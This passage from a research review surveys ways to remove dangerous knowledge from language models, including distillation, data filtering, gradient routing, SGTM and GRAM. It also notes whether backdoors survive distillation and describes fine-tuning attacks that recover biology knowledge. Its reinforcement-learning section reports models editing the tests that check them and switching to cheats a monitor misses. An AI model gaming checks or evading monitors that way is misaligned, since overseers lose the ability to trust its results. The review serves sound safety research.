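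The trait could survive in two ways. Distillation might never overwrite the relevant weights, particularly if the training text never triggers the backdoor. The student might also relearn the trait from faint patterns in the teacher's outputs. In experiments on subliminal learning, this kind of transfer was far stronger when teacher and student shared their starting weights, a condition UNDO partly recreates.

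UNDO provides only indirect evidence for either route. The relearning curves show that a student with a small a keeps more usable Korean than one with a large a, so traces of a suppressed skill persist in the weights. Nobody deliberately gave these teachers a hidden trait and looked for it in the students. When a reader asked whether distillation would pass on good behaviour, one of the UNDO researchers expected outward habits, such as resisting manipulative prompts, to transfer and perhaps become firmer, but was unsure about deeper properties, such as a hidden goal.

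An experiment at the scale of the Korean models could settle much of this. Researchers would plant a backdoor in a teacher, distil it into students with a range of values for a, and test each student with the secret phrase. If the backdoor fades only at high values, an UNDO run that uses little compute would be a poor way to clean a model that someone may have tampered with.

### How far a match with the oracle goes

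If a student that began with random weights relearns the target knowledge faster than an oracle, the advantage must have come from distillation. Relearning tests on pruned or unlearned models are harder to interpret because the old weights are always a possible source of the advantage.

A student that relearns as slowly as the oracle could still have knowledge the oracle lacks. Lee and colleagues measured average loss on Korean text and average accuracy on arithmetic. If a few hundred memorised Korean sentences had passed from teacher to student, these averages would hardly have changed. Relearning curves for a broad skill therefore can't show that all of the knowledge was removed.

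Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts would be a useful addition, with the facts suppressed in the teacher before distillation. The experiment would be affordable with models of this size. An oracle retrained the same way as the student would show how many of the held-out facts a model can guess, and any fact the student got right more often than the oracle must have leaked during distillation.

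The choice of targets also made the task easier. Korean has its own script and a multiplication sign is easy to recognize, so a teacher model can learn to be uninformative on exactly the right text. Dangerous biology shares its vocabulary, methods and much of its reasoning with ordinary biology. A teacher model that is still useful to medical students will answer many questions closely related to the forbidden ones, and the student model will learn from those answers.

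## Training runs that reserve parameters for removable knowledge

Every method described so far starts with a model that has already learned the target knowledge. A developer who has not yet trained the model can instead leave the relevant text out of the training data, or can reserve some weights for the target knowledge, direct what the model learns about it into those weights, and delete them after training. Unlike selective pruning, this second approach does not require a search for a knowledge-critical subnetwork, because the developer chose its location before training.

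### Leaving the text out

Data filtering is the baseline for methods that reserve parameters for removable knowledge, because a model trained on perfectly filtered text represents the ideal result. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A less strict version used a small classifier to check those documents a second time. Even the most compute-intensive filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

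On a version of the WMDP biology test that excluded questions models could guess from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the most strongly filtered one 35.4%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, and guessing would give 25%. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of risky biology, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood.

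O'Brien and colleagues also tried a milder attack, fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Because this text teaches little about dangerous viruses, the test reveals more about what the weights already held. The filtered models' scores did not change. But the attack quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous text, so circuit breaking must have left much of the knowledge in place.

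Filtering depends on good labels, which are hard to get. In a test set rich in biology papers, the list of terms caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. On the open web, a Llama model classed only 11% of about 75,000 flagged pages as relevant. The strongest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, so it probably discarded about eight harmless pages for each relevant one. A stricter threshold for the classifier reduced the share removed to 0.9%, but a filter that removes fewer documents also misses more of the relevant ones, and the model learns from those as it does from any other text.

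### Controlling which weights a text can change

Gradient routing is meant to reduce the damage from missed text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and LACUNA later used it to plant personal data in chosen weights. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks parts of the backward pass depending on the text, so that a given text can change only certain weights.

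Cloud and colleagues added spare neurons to a model, routed updates from the target text into them during training, and then deleted them. They then fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the damage. They tested this on a model with 28 million weights, targeting all children's stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When the researchers labelled only some of these stories, routing suppressed the target better than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data, even after retraining on 64 of the target stories, though the model became worse at other stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU once the researchers allowed for the general damage to the model.

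A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, gave a mixed result. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on risky biology papers. Only after a short repair was the increase larger on biology than on web text. The researchers then retrained the model on two biology examples, which left its loss 0.18 above the original on biology and 0.03 above on web text. Two examples make a very weak attack, so this is better evidence that the knowledge was partly localised than that it was gone.

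### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer, and sorts the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Reserved weights in the forward pass | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as target | On | Reserved weights only |
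| Confidently labelled as other | Off | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Switching them off for some of the ordinary text during training adjusts the shared weights to work without them, which limits the damage from the deletion.

SGTM also blocks updates differently from the original method. Cloud and colleagues blocked the error signal as it travelled back through the network. This also changed the updates to earlier weights, and it still let target text alter some weights outside the reserved part. SGTM lets the signal travel normally, computes every update, and then discards the updates to shared weights.

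### A network with one reserved neuron

Suppose a network has one shared and one reserved neuron, and each passes on a signal of 1 when the word "virus" appears. Their outgoing weights, s and r, add up to the model's score for the right next word, and training aims for a score of 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − s − r)²

With a learning rate of 0.5, each step adds half of the remaining error to every weight that the text is allowed to change. Both weights start at zero, and the developer has labelled three biology sentences and missed a fourth:

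| Sentence | Error before the step | Shared weight s after | Reserved weight r after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labelled | 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Missed | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |

Deleting the reserved neuron leaves the score s at 0.0625. A filter would have removed the first three sentences but missed the fourth. Without a reserved neuron to reduce the error, that sentence alone would have raised s to 0.5, which is eight times as high.

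Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Training on labelled examples creates features in the reserved part of the model. Those features also help the model predict related unlabelled text, so little error remains for the shared weights to learn from.

The toy network also shows when absorption fails. If the missed sentence comes first, both weights rise to 0.5, which removes the error, so s stays at 0.5. If the developer mislabels the sentence as other, the reserved neuron is off and s again rises to 0.5. SGTM therefore labels only a small share of the text as other. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design whose separate modules for target and other text never run together.

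There is some direct evidence of absorption in real models. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one entry in the list of numbers passed between layers. After training, that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and then measured the updates that unlabelled text would cause. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But the shared weights would have received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size cannot fully explain why those weights retained so little Spanish. They suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

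### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, which comes to about 4 million weights.

They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, where much biology appears in passing. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. The table also gives each model's final performance as lost compute. A value of 38% means that an ordinary model would have done equally well with 38% less training:

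| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover (millions) | Lost compute, biology (%) | Lost compute, related subjects (%) | Lost compute, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 | not given | not given | not given |
| Weak filter | 85 | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 92 | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 92 | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filters have negative values for general knowledge because their models used the freed training steps on other text. Shilov and colleagues report SGTM's compute penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others. Both figures are far below the compute UNDO needed to match an oracle.

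The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker therefore had to supply about two-thirds as much biology as the unfiltered model had learned from, which looks much more like learning the subject than recovering it. For RMU, the figure was a tenth. SGTM and the weak filter differ by only 25 fine-tuning steps, too few to rank them.

A model that is slightly worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues used earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general performance matched SGTM's. The SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed.

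Deletion also contributed less to SGTM's effect than its design suggests. Before the deletion, the model was already as poor at biology as an ordinary model with 85% less training, so the reserved weights had never learned the subject well. With a looser setting, which let biology text change some shared weights, the equivalent reduction in training was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, a somewhat weaker removal than filtering achieved. Developers who want both a full and a restricted model from one training run would need such a compromise.

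### How much mislabelled text leaks

Shilov and colleagues used the English and Spanish stories to measure how much the shared weights learn from missed text. In one run with a 64-million-weight model, they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage is the ratio of the two amounts:

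965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because missed text trains the model normally. In the 64-million-weight model, SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as model size rose from 8 to 64 million weights.

These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model give Spanish words unrealistically low probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model retains some Spanish. In their main results, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting each word's score after training. They left the correction out of the leakage measurements to simplify the comparison between model sizes.

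### One model with several switches

A vaccine researcher may need the same knowledge of viruses that a developer wants to keep from the public. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that produces all the versions in one run. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject beside the main feed-forward network in each layer. Virology text runs through both the main network and the virology module, always updating the module but only sometimes updating the shared weights. General text sometimes runs with a random module switched on, so that the main network works with or without the modules.

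The developer can then switch on any combination for a particular user, and four modules allow 16 combinations. Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on a model with 26 million weights and four story topics. They report a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance:

| Method | Main text | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
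|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Maximum entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics removed from their training data, because predicting a story about aliens depends mostly on ordinary English. Their score is therefore a better baseline for GRAM here than zero.

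An 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their training compute. Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The performance gap between kept and removed subjects widened as models grew, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. They ran the two largest sizes only once. With its virology module on, the 5-billion-parameter model did better on virology than the trend predicted, which they attribute to a change in how that run combined its updates.

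GRAM did better than filtering when labels were incomplete, as expected from absorption. With half the labels missing, a 400-million-parameter model trained with GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

The fine-tuning attack on the larger models used only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models. GRAM's main settings also sacrifice some removal for a better model by letting target knowledge into the shared weights, which stay after removal. In the 800-million-weight model, half of the text on restricted subjects updated these weights as well. In trials on the story topics, raising that share from none to all increased the score on removed topics after fine-tuning from 0.78 to 0.97, but it also improved performance on the main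 text and kept topics.

### Routing during reinforcement learning

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to earn rewards by cheating. Developers can penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor only to decide which weights to update. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a frozen model. Answers that the monitor flags update only one set, which the developer later deletes. All other answers update both sets.

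In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by editing a program, and could edit the test that checked its answer. The monitor detected only answers that replaced the test with one that always passes. Before training, the model cheated 4.7% of the time and solved 60.2% of puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible. Training with a penalty stopped the detectable cheat, but the model learned to remove the rule about using each number once in about 26% of its answers. After training with GRAFT and deleting the reserved neurons, the model cheated 1.6% of the time and solved 79.2% of the puzzles. With the same neurons added but the updates not routed, the model cheated about 22% of the time.

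Absorption probably contributed little to this success. The model with both sets of neurons learned the detectable cheat, which already earned full reward, so it never learned the others. On some of six simpler tasks, a model with 135 million weights did cheat undetectably throughout training, and deletion still suppressed the cheating. But models trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than models trained with penalties. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak because their exploratory measurements did not show the clear separation in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues found.

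They also trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding agents, half of which showed cheating, with a fifth of the cheating transcripts labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did. The original model cheated about 30% of the time, as did a model trained only on the honest transcripts. They ran each method only once, and the results were less clear without the prompt.

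The original model cheated on request and GRAFT left its weights frozen, so a rate of zero must mean that the added neurons suppressed an ability to cheat that the model still had. Routing in this setting can stop a model from acquiring a bad habit, but it doesn't remove what the model already knew.

### Objections to reserving weights

A developer has to choose the subject before training. If a different subject later proves dangerous, the reserved weights don't help, and the developer must retrain the model or use ordinary unlearning. Covering many subjects from the start partly solves this. In small story models, Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 with little effect on the main text, though removal became slightly weaker. Absorption also helps when the labels cover only part of a subject, but it does not extend to unrelated subjects.

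Most of the evidence comes from small models. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept because their models are too small to get meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP. Biology also probably made up a larger share of their text than dangerous material would in a real training set. Leakage fell as model size increased, and GRAM's gap was wider in larger models. Both trends are encouraging, but the leakage trend covers only an eightfold range of sizes.

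SGTM also lost 38% on the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science, which would be a serious problem for a medical model. Shilov and colleagues reply that the strict filter lost 67%, and that SGTM had less biology knowledge than either filtered model when they performed equally well on these subjects. The weak filter's 7% loss suggests that some loss is unavoidable, because biology articles help a model learn medicine. Cloud and colleagues say only that routing might make the trade-off more efficient.

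The most obvious weakness is that a stored module can be switched back on. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's strength from zero to one restored knowledge of the subject to the ordinary model's level. This is useful to a company that serves trusted users from its own computers, but anyone who steals the complete model also gets the restricted knowledge. Before a public release, the developer can delete the modules, which leaves an attacker only the shared weights to work with.

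Deletion also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions about dangerous biology, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but not when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness and present the method as one layer of defence among several.

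### What the shared weights can still hold

Unlike ordinary pruning, reserving weights gives researchers a record of which text could change which weights. If target knowledge survives the deletion, it must have entered the shared weights through text the labels missed, updates the developer allowed, or related subjects from which it can be inferred.

Even with perfect labels, SGTM would not quite guarantee removal in Deeb and Roger's sense. Labelled biology text never changes the shared weights directly. But the reserved weights are active while the model trains on unlabelled text, so what they have learned affects the error and therefore the updates to the shared weights. A trace of the target text could reach the shared weights this way. Filtering with perfect labels avoids this because the model never trains on the target text. With imperfect labels, the experiments suggest that less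 of the target knowledge gets through with routing than with filtering.

A few hundred facts could survive here too without noticeably changing average loss or relearning speed, so Deeb and Roger's retraining test would be a useful check. To run it, researchers would put random facts, such as invented birth years, only in the target text and use a model trained on filtered data as the control.
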